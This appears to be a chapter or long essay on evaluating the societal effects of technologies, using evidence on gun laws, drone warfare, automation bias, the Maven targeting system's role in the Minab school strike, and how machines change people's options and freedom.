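Since 2016 the research organisation RAND has reviewed studies of how gun laws affect deaths, crime and the lawful use of guns. The fifth and last scheduled edition of the review, published in January (RAND, 2026), covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. The reviewers rate the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect.

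*What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) summarises ratings of the evidence on gun laws. There is "supportive" evidence, the top rating, that laws making adults store guns out of children's reach reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people. There is also supportive evidence that two kinds of law increase killings: "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria, and "stand-your-ground" laws, which give people more legal protection if they use deadly force in public. There is moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, and only limited evidence that "red-flag" laws, which let courts temporarily take guns from people in crisis, reduce suicides.

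The effects can be modest even where the evidence is good. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that laws on children's access reduce all firearm deaths by about 6% from the fifth year on, with a plausible range from an 11% reduction to none. It estimates a 5% reduction for waiting periods and a 2% increase for background checks, but both ranges include increases and decreases.

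The main weakness of this research is that states choose their own laws. A state that passes a storage law may also differ in policing, poverty or attitudes to guns, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for these differences. The effect of a law is also not a measure of the effect of having a gun, since a law that owners ignore may have little effect even if access to guns matters a great deal. The review is therefore better evidence about how to regulate guns than about what America would be like without them.

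RAND's reviewers found the evidence on how most gun laws affect mass shootings inconclusive. This means that the studies don't establish whether the laws have an effect, not that they have none. Mass shootings are rare, so even a useful law may not produce a clear change in the numbers. Research on defensive gun use, hunting and recreation, and the gun industry also has large gaps.

Those gaps make it hard to judge guns as a whole, because they mostly concern the benefits. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) put the number of Americans who hunt or shoot for sport at 10 to 20 million a year. Researchers can count gun deaths, but they know much less about what gun owners would lose under stricter laws.

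### How often guns protect people

Protection is the main reason Americans give for buying guns, but estimates of how often they use them in self-defence range from 108,000 times a year, in the government's survey of crime victims, to 2.5 million, in smaller telephone surveys (*Defensive Gun Uses*). The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in what people mean by defensive use, but notes that even the lowest estimate implies hundreds of cases a day.

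One reason the estimates vary is that even a small share of false answers can greatly inflate the count of a rare event. If one in a hundred of the country's roughly 250 million adults wrongly answered yes, that would add 2.5 million uses. The crime survey may instead miss some uses, because it asks only people who report having been victims of a crime.

Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, surveyed 3,000 American adults who had access to a gun. Of these, 91.7% had never used one defensively, and fewer than 1% had done so in the past year. By comparison, 18.5% said someone had threatened them with a gun at some point. Anestis and colleagues conclude that political debate about guns gives defensive use too much weight.

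Their comparison supports that conclusion only in part. A gun, like a smoke alarm, may be worth having even if most owners never need it. It may also deter a burglar without the owner ever knowing, so a survey of owners would not count it. But people who say they used a gun in self-defence may have started the quarrel or misjudged the danger.

News reports are a poor guide to defensive gun use because they rarely cover cases such as a burglar running away at the sight of a pistol. *Defensive gun use* (Hemenway, Shawah and Lites, 2022) examined 418 incidents that the American press reported in four months of 2019. The defender fired in almost 90% of them, whereas defenders in the survey by Anestis and colleagues most often just showed the gun.

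None of these counts shows how many people would have been harmed if they had not had a gun, which is the most important thing to know when judging the benefits. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar victims, with and without guns, facing similar attackers. Anestis and colleagues cite earlier research that found little evidence that using a gun prevents injury or property loss, but this is not strong evidence that guns have no such benefit.

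The gun example supports part of what Robbins says. Having a gun at hand very probably causes deaths, even when its owner understands it and is responsible for it. The studies do not show that guns make American society worse on balance, because nobody has measured the benefits nearly as well as the harms. Someone who values protection or hunting highly could accept all the suicide figures and still want guns to be legal.

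### Whether drones make it easier to go to war

Robbins cites *The legal and ethical implications of drone warfare*, a 2015 article by the political scientist Michael Boyle, for the claim that human-controlled drones lower the barrier to war. A president who sends soldiers or pilots risks their lives, and their deaths turn voters against a war. A drone removes most of that risk, so strikes that were not worth it before become attractive, just as the fast train made Broadway worth the journey.

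The number of American strikes seems to give this only limited support. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, most of them by drone, and estimated that the strikes under Obama killed between 384 and 807 civilians. But in Pakistan the yearly number fell from more than 100 in 2010 to three in 2016, though Obama was president throughout and there was no shortage of drones. Strikes in Yemen rose steeply in 2017 after Donald Trump loosened the rules. In Somalia they fell under Joe Biden, who tightened the rules again, and rose in Trump's second term.

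Drones made these campaigns possible, but presidents' choices explain much of their rise and fall. The counts also leave out what the same presidents would have done without drones. Obama might have sent bombers or commandos, or done nothing. The case against drones is much stronger if he would have done nothing.

The American intervention in Libya in 2011 offers a better clue. A US law limits how long a president can keep forces in "hostilities" without Congress's approval. The Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. Piloted aircraft also took part, so drones were not the only reason the risk was low. Still, the case shows how removing the danger to one's own side can weaken a legal check as well as a political one.

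Survey experiments can vary the weapon while keeping the rest of the situation the same. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke described possible military operations to Americans and varied the means of attack. Respondents tended to support using drones more than using ground troops, but their support also depended on the purpose of the operation and the expected harm to civilians. This fits the claim that lower risk makes force more acceptable to the public. It does not show that presidents start more wars as a result, since they also have to consider allies, money and retaliation.

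For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through simulated crises in which an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players who lost a drone escalated less. With no dead crew to avenge, they had less reason to retaliate forcefully. A survey experiment supported the result.

In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But drones can also cause a crisis. In January 2020, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops.

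In the later book *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to use force more often but make the resulting clashes less likely to grow into larger wars. The evidence for the second claim comes largely from simulations, where participants don't face a real enemy or an angry public. If the argument is right, the phrase "lowering the barrier to war" conflates how often states use force with how likely they are to end up in a larger war, and one can rise while the other falls. Frequent small strikes may be better than a rare large war, but the people who live under them may reasonably disagree with the country that sends the drones.

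Drones are also a less clear case of good control than Robbins suggests. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after mistaking an aid worker for a terrorist. Humans chose the target, but they lacked the adequate information about it that Article 36 requires for meaningful human control. Better intelligence could prevent such mistakes, but it would not stop a government from ordering more strikes when drones make them easier to carry out, and it might even encourage more strikes.

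### What carries over to AI

AI targeting systems closely resemble guns and drones, but most AI machines are not weapons. A gun works by injuring someone or threatening to, so harm is part of its normal use. Software that summarises medical records or ranks job applicants has a different purpose, and any harm it does to society is likely to be slower and easier to reverse. The suicide figures are therefore no reason to expect harm on a similar scale from AI in general.

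Like guns and drones, AI machines can change how often people do something by making it easier. Whether this is bad depends on what the difficulty was preventing. Difficulty finding a lethal method may save the life of a person in crisis. But difficulty getting a medical diagnosis usually protects nobody, so a machine that reduces it may do a great deal of good.

The gun studies also show why counting how often people use a machine for good or ill is not enough. The California researchers checked whether suicides by other methods offset the difference in firearm suicides. The equivalent question for an AI system that writes fraudulent messages is how many of the frauds would have happened without it. The drone counts lack such a comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 563 strikes would have happened in some other form without drones.

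Results from one state or country may not hold in another. Studdert and colleagues warn that the link between gun ownership and suicide could be stronger outside California, which has a waiting period and stricter gun laws than many other states. RAND reports that Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher suicide rates than other states with similar levels of gun ownership. Soldiers who keep rifles at home in Israel and Switzerland are subject to different rules from American gun owners. An AI system could likewise do much more damage where people cannot appeal against its decisions than where they can.

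AI systems are also harder to study over long periods than handguns are. A handgun bought in 2004 worked in much the same way in 2016, so the findings of a 12-year study could be useful for handguns still on sale. An AI system may change several times a year, so the one researchers had studied would probably no longer exist after 12 years. California keeps records of who acquired a handgun and when, but few places keep similar records for AI systems.

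## Setting up an evaluation: the machine, the comparison and the control

Before collecting evidence, an evaluator has to decide what to judge, what to compare it with, and whose gains and losses to count. The evaluator also has to find out whether the people in charge of the machine really control it. A different answer to any of these questions can reverse the verdict on the same machine.

### Choosing what to judge

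A driverless car contains many smaller machines. One algorithm might count the people in the car from an image of its interior. Its input, output and function are clear, so it is easy to envelop. Robbins points out that many parts could pass individually while the car as a whole fails, because almost anything can happen on a road. He concludes that the evaluation should cover the whole car, since people experience its turns and braking. The parts still need checking, but the carmaker is their user.

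The same reasoning extends beyond a single car. Traffic as a whole affects people in a city, and a hundred thousand driverless cars can clog streets that one car would hardly affect. An evaluator can therefore also judge the use of the machine at a stated scale, including its operators and the rules they follow, and this is usually the right choice for a societal-impact evaluation. In the fishing example, nobody can tell whether the new net is good without knowing how many boats will use it.

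A common mistake is to judge a whole system from evidence about one part. For example, the maker of hiring software might demonstrate that it always gives the same interview the same score. This wouldn't show whether managers will look beyond the score, or what happens to applicants in a town where every large employer buys the product. The evaluator should also record which version of an AI system the evaluation covers and which changes would require a new one.

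### Choosing the comparison

The baseline is what would happen without the machine. That could mean using no machine at all, keeping the present method, or, if a rival will sell something similar anyway, using the rival's machine. When Robbins considers a cardiac arrest that the emergency-call algorithm misses, he compares it with the same call without the algorithm. In that case, using no machine is the same as keeping the present method, but the two differ when the present method is itself a machine.

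Suppose a company wants to run cheap driverless taxis in a town that now has human-driven ones. With the company's taxis, the town would have 70 serious road injuries a year. The table compares this invented figure with three baselines.

| What the town would otherwise have | Serious injuries a year | Effect of choosing the company's taxis |
|---|---|---|
| No taxis at all | 40 | 30 more |
| Human-driven taxis, as now | 60 | 10 more |
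| A rival's driverless taxis | 80 | 10 fewer |

The town would have 10 fewer injuries a year with the company's taxis than with the rival's, but 10 more than it has now, so the company and its critics can both truthfully cite the figure that supports their case. A full comparison would also count the value of the extra rides, especially to people who cannot drive.

The comparison with the rival works only if the rival would otherwise take over. If the chance of that is *p*, the town can expect 60 + 20*p* injuries a year without the company's taxis. This is more than 70 only if *p* is above one half. The calculation also assumes that the rival stays away once the company has arrived. Two companies could each use the other to justify a service that leaves the town worse off than it is today.

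The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. A company usually cannot stop its rival, so it has some reason to include the rival's taxis in its baseline. A council that licenses taxis can refuse both companies, so it should normally compare each company's taxis with what the town has now.

Sometimes nobody knows how well the present method works. Robbins imagines an algorithm that searches social media for people at risk of radicalisation. It might wrongly flag fewer people than human analysts do, but he thinks this would be nearly impossible to verify, especially before anyone used the algorithm. An evaluator can then give a range for the baseline and check whether the verdict is the same at both ends.

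### Choosing the people and the time span

Users and operators are easy to count because companies have records of them. Robbins also considers bystanders, people who have to deal with a machine they did not choose, such as a cyclist who meets an autonomous car and does not know how to act around it. People who would have benefited from a machine that society rejected are even harder to find. A patient who is misdiagnosed by a medical algorithm may complain, but a patient who would have lived if the hospital had been allowed to use it will probably never be identified.

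Leaving a group out of an evaluation can decide the result. If an evaluation of drones counts only the deaths of a country's own soldiers, it will almost always favour drones. A government may give its own citizens priority, but it should say so and show how the result changes if it counts foreigners equally.

The time span matters for similar reasons. Robbins discusses Elon Musk's claim that people who oppose autonomous cars are "killing people", because the cars will save lives in the long run. Suppose such cars cause 10 extra deaths a year for three years and then prevent 5 a year. Total deaths would be higher with the cars than without them until the end of the ninth year, and lower after that. The cars would therefore fail an evaluation covering five years but pass one covering 20.

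The longer span is not automatically better, because the lives saved later are a forecast and the people who die in the early years are not the ones who benefit later. Human driving may also become safer over those 20 years, so an evaluator should not assume a constant baseline.

### Checking that the control is real

Under nominal control, a human is formally in charge but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change the result. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and reports evidence suggesting that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. It finds that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

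Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

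These radiologists were qualified and free to disagree, so having a qualified person with authority does not guarantee control. But the experimenters had made up the suggestions, and a hospital might never buy a system that was wrong so often. The results therefore show how people can respond to bad advice, but not how often this happens in practice.

Relying on a machine can also improve decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Whether relying on the machine helps them therefore depends largely on how often it is wrong.

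The task also affects the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it, so some of the best-known results may exaggerate automation bias among professionals.

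Two newer studies are also fairly reassuring. For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025 to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They followed wrong advice in 3.9% of their answers, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets were volunteers answering a short survey, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for a decision.

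The other study, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, was a randomised trial in real clinics. The notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help did not differ detectably from the notes of doctors without it, which suggests the doctors were not simply copying what the chatbot wrote. The result is weaker evidence of what they would do in the rare case where the chatbot was badly wrong.

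Control can also weaken over time. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) adds that people who supervise largely autonomous systems get bored, and that the skills needed to question such systems disappear as automation spreads. An operator who catches mistakes in the first month may miss them after a year with hardly any.

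Operators should not necessarily overrule machines more often, because they may reject output that is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

For the same reason, an evaluator cannot judge control just by counting how often operators overrule the machine. An operator who accepts 99% of its suggestions may be careless, or the machine may be right 99% of the time. A better check is to put some deliberately wrong suggestions into realistic practice cases, with the usual workload and deadlines, and count how many the operators catch. Green wants government agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they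 adopt an algorithm.

Someone can also have real control over a machine without being present when it acts. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that soldiers can control a weapon they cannot call back if they limit its targets and area of operation in advance. An evaluator who looks only for a person at a screen could miss this kind of control.

### Separating failures of control from effects on society

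Once the evaluator knows how good the control is, it helps to ask whether each harm would remain if every operator understood the machine and it did exactly what the operator intended. Harms that would remain belong to the societal-impact evaluation, and the rest are failures of control.

For example, if a driverless car fails to notice a cyclist and crashes, the crash is a failure of control because nobody intended the car to behave that way. If owners send their empty cars around the block to avoid paying for parking, the cars are doing what the owners want, so the resulting traffic jam would remain even under meaningful human control. Emergency operators who fully understood the limits of the cardiac arrest algorithm would not rely too much on an output of "false", so any harm from such overreliance is a failure of control even if the software works as designed.

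The test does not show how much a harm matters. Wood describes a smart thermostat that cools an office to keep its owner comfortable in a thick sweater, which could make a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. Wood argues that the thermostat is still under the owner's control and that the owner has forgotten about the colleague. This harm would remain under the test, but a single case like this gives society little reason to reject thermostats. The harm would matter more if thousands of offices became too cold for some of the people working in them.

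The test also assumes perfect operators, which no real machine has. It helps to identify the remedy to try first. But if people keep following a machine's bad advice after training and better design, the resulting harm has to count against the machine in the final decision, even if someone has called it a failure of control.

### The Maven system and the strike on Minab

The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir, combines military intelligence and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American unit used it to match the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit needed 20 people, while the earlier team had needed more than 2,000.

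The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly.

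Several explanations have appeared in the press, and more than one may be true. Shafirko (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Vesti, relays a Bloomberg report that an American analyst had noticed years earlier that the former military site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, so the information never reached commanders. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

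Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have had real control, because they may have had only a few moments to decide and an outdated file.

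The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon began an inquiry in March. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The public therefore does not know who approved the target, how long they spent on it or exactly what Maven showed them, so nobody outside the inquiry can say how much the software is to blame.

If the attackers meant to hit a military site, the deaths at the school were a failure of control. They would not have happened if the operators had known how old the information was and the system had directed them only to the kind of target they intended. This holds whether the main cause was the database, the software or the lack of staff. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That finding doesn't necessarily mean anyone knew the building was a school,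 but if someone did and attacked anyway, they had control and misused it.

Making so many strikes feasible has a separate effect. Suppose a team without the software prepares 100 strikes a day and 2% hit the wrong target, while a team with it prepares 1,000 and 1% do. Each strike is then half as likely to be a mistake, but the number of mistakes rises from 2 to 10 a day. Someone who judges only single strikes will see an improvement, even though the campaign as a whole may be a disaster.

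Even if the error rate fell to zero, the other 900 strikes a day would still kill the people the operators meant to kill, and bystanders whose deaths the planners had foreseen and accepted. This harm would remain under the test, so it belongs in the societal-impact evaluation, along with any benefit from a shorter war or fewer losses among the attackers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Fighting was still going on nearly nine months after the war began, but nobody knows how long it would have lasted with fewer strikes.

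It is also not known how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on Maven. Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key reason the United States could attack so many targets so quickly. But the military also needed aircraft, missiles and a president willing to use them. Without Maven, it might have assigned thousands more people to targeting, or attacked more slowly.

The number of strikes can also affect how well people control each one. Feldstein said that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but we can't infer from this how long people spent on each, because teams can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance. If commanders use the time that software saves to attack more targets, people may have no more time to check each one than before.

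The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the US command responsible for the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes may prevent another strike like the one on Minab, but they could also encourage more strikes, as with drones.

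## Finding out how a machine changes people's choices

Targeting software lets commanders strike a thousand targets in a day, and it makes life more dangerous for everyone who lives near a target. Machines that hurt nobody also change what people can do, whether or not they use the machines. An evaluator can record these effects as changes in people's option sets, using the broad definition of costs in Morrow's model.

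The record should cover users, non-users and the people on whom others use the machine, and one person can belong to more than one group. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, give the example of a girl from a conservative religious community. She might once have broken its rules in private with her friends, but now any of them could film her on a phone and share the video. She can still do everything she did before, but at a greater risk of punishment. A survey of phone owners might miss this, because she may well own a phone and be happy with it.

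### Six kinds of change to look for

Danaher and Sætra list six mechanisms by which technology changes people's moral beliefs and practices. Most of them work by affecting people's options, so an evaluator can also use the list as a reminder of what to look for.

The most obvious way a machine changes people's choices is by giving them a new option. Mechanical ventilators allowed doctors to keep a patient's body alive after the brain had stopped working, which preserved organs for transplant that would otherwise have been lost. Doctors then had to decide whether they were allowed to do this, and a new definition of death, "brain death", settled the question. Hopster and Rueda (2025) use this case in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* to argue that a technology's moral effects also depend on the concepts people use to understand it. The same ventilator could therefore lead to different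 choices in a country that defines death differently.

A machine can also change how risky or difficult an existing option is. Sex outside marriage was always possible, but without contraception the risk of an unwanted pregnancy was more than 85% a year by some estimates. Effective contraception cut that risk to below 5%. Realistic fake videos, by contrast, make it harder to find out what really happened.

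Some machines make new relationships possible, either with distant people or with the machines themselves. Danaher has argued that a relationship with a robot can have the same kind of value as one with a person, but Sætra thinks that love between a person and a robot would be deficient because it would rest on power, convenience and control rather than mutual respect.

A machine can change what people in existing relationships expect of one another. Washing machines and microwave ovens cut the time housework took, which made it easier for women to have careers. People also came to expect women to have them, and to feel that those who stayed at home were not doing their share. Other researchers argue that washing machines mostly raised the standard of cleanliness, so women washed clothes more often. Danaher and Sætra do not choose between these accounts, but on either one the machine changed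 what families expected of women.

A machine can also shift the balance of power between people. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers. Salespeople used to meet customers in a showroom, where the customers knew little about prices and found it hard to leave. The salespeople often lied and put on an act to make the purchase seem urgent. Once customers could compare prices on the internet and negotiate by phone, they could hang up, so the salespeople lost much of their ability to pressure them and became more honest.

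Finally, a machine can change how people see a situation. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's example is obstetric ultrasound, which shows a fetus on a screen and measures signs of its health, such as the fold at the back of its neck. In Verbeek's words, this "'translates' the unborn child into a possible patient". Where abortion is available, it also requires expectant parents to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The effect depends on what the parents already believe. Someone who thinks of the fetus as a child may feel more protective after seeing it, while someone else may think mainly about preventing a serious illness.

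These mechanisms overlap, and a smartphone involves all six, so an evaluator who adds up their effects may count the same one several times. It is safer to use the list to find changes and then record each change once, under the person whose options it affects.

Danaher and Sætra also hypothesize that technology tends to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice while increasing the long-term ones. Cars and planes were convenient at once, but people learned much later how their emissions affected the air and the climate. If this pattern is common, a record made in the first month will tend to understate the machine's drawbacks.

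### How one person's new option removes another's

Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) gives Californian figures for the tomato harvester that drove many small farmers out of business. Each machine cost more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while total production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Plant breeders had also developed tomatoes tough enough to survive the machine, and Winner says they tasted worse.

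A record of changed options would have a separate entry for each of these groups. Large growers gained a cheaper way to harvest. Small growers could still pick by hand, but could no longer make a living from it. Farm workers lost jobs they had relied on. Shoppers got cheaper tomatoes, but may have found it harder to find tasty ones. The harvester probably did not cause all of this. A programme that brought in Mexican farm workers ended in 1964, so growers would have had fewer pickers even without the machine.

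When telephones were attached to the wall, anyone who left the house was out of reach and did not have to explain why. The mobile phone took away this option, which few people had thought of as one. People can still switch their phones off, but Danaher and Sætra point out that they now have to justify being unavailable. People who never wanted a mobile phone have lost the option too, because others now expect everyone to have one.

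Danaher and Sætra think that technology usually increases the total number of options in a society, even when some people lose options. An alcohol interlock, which stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, removes the option of driving drunk but gives drivers the option of installing one. If a court orders the device, the court gains the new option and the driver only loses one. This may be very good for other road users, but a total for the whole society would not show who gained options and who lost them.

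### When a machine becomes compulsory

A machine can also become so common that people can no longer manage without it. The social critic Ivan Illich called this a "radical monopoly" in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). An ordinary monopoly leaves customers with only one brand of car, while a radical monopoly means they need a car of some kind because the city no longer works for people on foot. In Los Angeles, Illich's example, homes, shops and jobs had spread so far apart that walking was hardly an option, even though no law required anyone to drive.

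In *Energy and Equity* (1974), Illich calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is less than 5 miles an hour, not much faster than walking. The calculation leaves out much of what the driver gained, such as a wider choice of jobs and a quick way to reach a hospital. But it shows that people spent some of their driving time covering distances that cars had helped to create.

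To detect a radical monopoly, an evaluator can compare what someone would lose by refusing the machine now with what they would lose after most other people have adopted it. If only one employer uses hiring software to conduct interviews, an applicant who objects to it can easily apply elsewhere. If every large employer in town uses it, the applicant is still free to refuse, but refusing could mean unemployment.

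### Whether more options mean more freedom

Counting options is one way to summarise all these changes. The philosopher Ian Carter measures a person's overall freedom as the share of all hypothetically possible options that are open to them. If 60 of 100 possible options are open to someone, a machine that opens one more raises the share to 61%. If the machine also closes one, the share stays at 60%, and the person is no freer than before.

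There is also a mathematical argument for counting. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible assumptions lead to what they call the "naive principle" of counting the available options. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, sets them out:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
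2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

For example, a person might spend an evening phoning a friend, going to choir practice, talking to chatbot A or talking to chatbot B. By the first assumption, having only the friend as an option offers the same freedom as having only chatbot A. By the third assumption, the two remain equal when the choir is added to both, so friend and choir offer the same freedom as chatbot A and choir. The choir alone also equals chatbot B alone, and adding chatbot A to both shows that chatbot A and choir equal the two chatbots. So a friend and a choir offer the same freedom as two chatbots. Similar steps show that larger sets of equal size offer equal freedom, and the second assumption ensures that a larger set always offers more freedom than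 a smaller one.

Few people would accept that result. The weak point is the third assumption, because chatbot B adds variety for someone who has only a friend to call but hardly any for someone who already has chatbot A. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed another rule, which sorts similar options into as few groups as possible and counts the groups. If someone has the friend, the choir and chatbot A, and then the choir closes and two more chatbots appear, they go from three options to four but from three groups to two. They are therefore less free under this rule, even though they would be freer if freedom were measured by the number of options.

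Another approach, which Klemisch-Ahlert proposed in 1993, takes account of the range of options. If trains leave at 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., a new train at noon doesn't widen the range, because it falls between the other two, even though it may be the only train that many passengers want.

Both improvements require someone to decide which differences matter. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* criticises Carter's measure on this point. Whether two options differ significantly seems to depend on what people value, but Carter wants to measure freedom without relying on values. Carter maintains that his measure can still account for variety. Others, such as the philosopher Joseph Raz, think the quality of options matters more than their number.

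Counting can also miss combinations of options. Danaher and Sætra imagine someone who has to choose between one friend's birthday party and another's retirement party until a car makes it possible to attend both. The list of parties is the same with or without the car, but the person has gained the option they wanted most. In practice, a list of whose options changed and how is more useful than a total.

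### How an option can harm the person who has it

Economists often value a set of options by the best one in it. On this view, an extra option cannot make a careful chooser worse off, because the chooser can ignore it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin disputed this in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982).

One of Dworkin's examples is prenatal testing. Before the tests existed, parents could not know whether a fetus had Down's syndrome. With a test and legal abortion, having the child becomes a choice that many people find terrifying. They have to weigh the child's suffering and their family's needs against the value of life and whether they see themselves as generous or selfish. Green agrees in *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of class notes from 2013, that the choice itself is a burden. Green adds that parents may face social pressure from both sides, and that society may feel less obliged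 to help if it sees the child as the parents' choice.

This burden comes from what the parents have to decide, not from having too many options. Evidence is weak for the popular theory that large selections overwhelm people. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined results from 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. Some experiments found that more options made people less satisfied, while others found the opposite. Most involved shopping, so they provide little evidence about decisions like the one these parents face.

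Giving people an option can also force them to choose. *Against the Right to Die* (Velleman, 1992) illustrates this with a dinner invitation. Once invited, a person can no longer stay at home by default and must either go or refuse. Suppose staying at home uninvited is worth 5 to them, going is worth 4 and refusing is worth 2. Their best choice after being invited is to go, but they would have been better off without the invitation.

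Velleman uses this to argue against giving patients a legal right to euthanasia, while accepting that death can be a benefit and that doctors should sometimes help. The argument assumes that patients never choose wrongly. A seriously ill patient may want to live if the question never comes up. Once the right exists, other people can regard staying alive as the patient's choice and expect reasons for it. Relatives who bear the cost of care need not say anything, because the patient can guess what they might think. The patient may then have good reason to choose death, although never having the option would have been better still.

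Velleman compares this to duelling. In a culture obsessed with honour, a man who refuses a duel looks like a coward, so fighting can be rational. If duelling is impossible, nobody can lose face by refusing. Velleman denies that the argument is paternalistic, because it does not depend on people choosing badly. The harm comes from the offer itself. Asking people first whether they want the offer often does not help, since that question can put them in the same position.

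The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that having an extra option can weaken someone in a negotiation. In Velleman's retelling, a union leader whose members will not accept a pay cut is in a strong position, because the employer knows that the leader cannot agree to one. Suppose a contract without a cut is worth 10 to the union, a contract with a cut 7, and a strike 4. If the employer would rather pay in full than face a strike, the union gets 10. If the members then authorise the leader to accept a cut, the employer can hold out for one. The leader does better to accept it than to call a strike, so the extra option leaves the union with 7 instead of 10.

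A machine can weaken someone by giving them another option. In one of Schelling's examples, an ambassador has a bargaining advantage because they cannot reach the head of state to ask for new instructions, and so cannot give way. A mobile phone would remove that advantage. Similarly, Dworkin's night cashier is safer if they cannot open the shop's safe, because a robber has less reason to threaten them. In a negotiation, though, the other side gains when the ambassador's position weakens, so the ambassador's loss may not be a loss to society.

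### The case for adding the option anyway

A defender of liberty can accept all these examples and still object to withholding the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) defines negative liberty as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. Withholding prenatal tests to spare some parents a painful decision would put an obstacle in the way of other parents who want to know. Parents who dislike being offered a test can still decline it, though declining may have drawbacks, while those who want a test and cannot get one may have no alternative.

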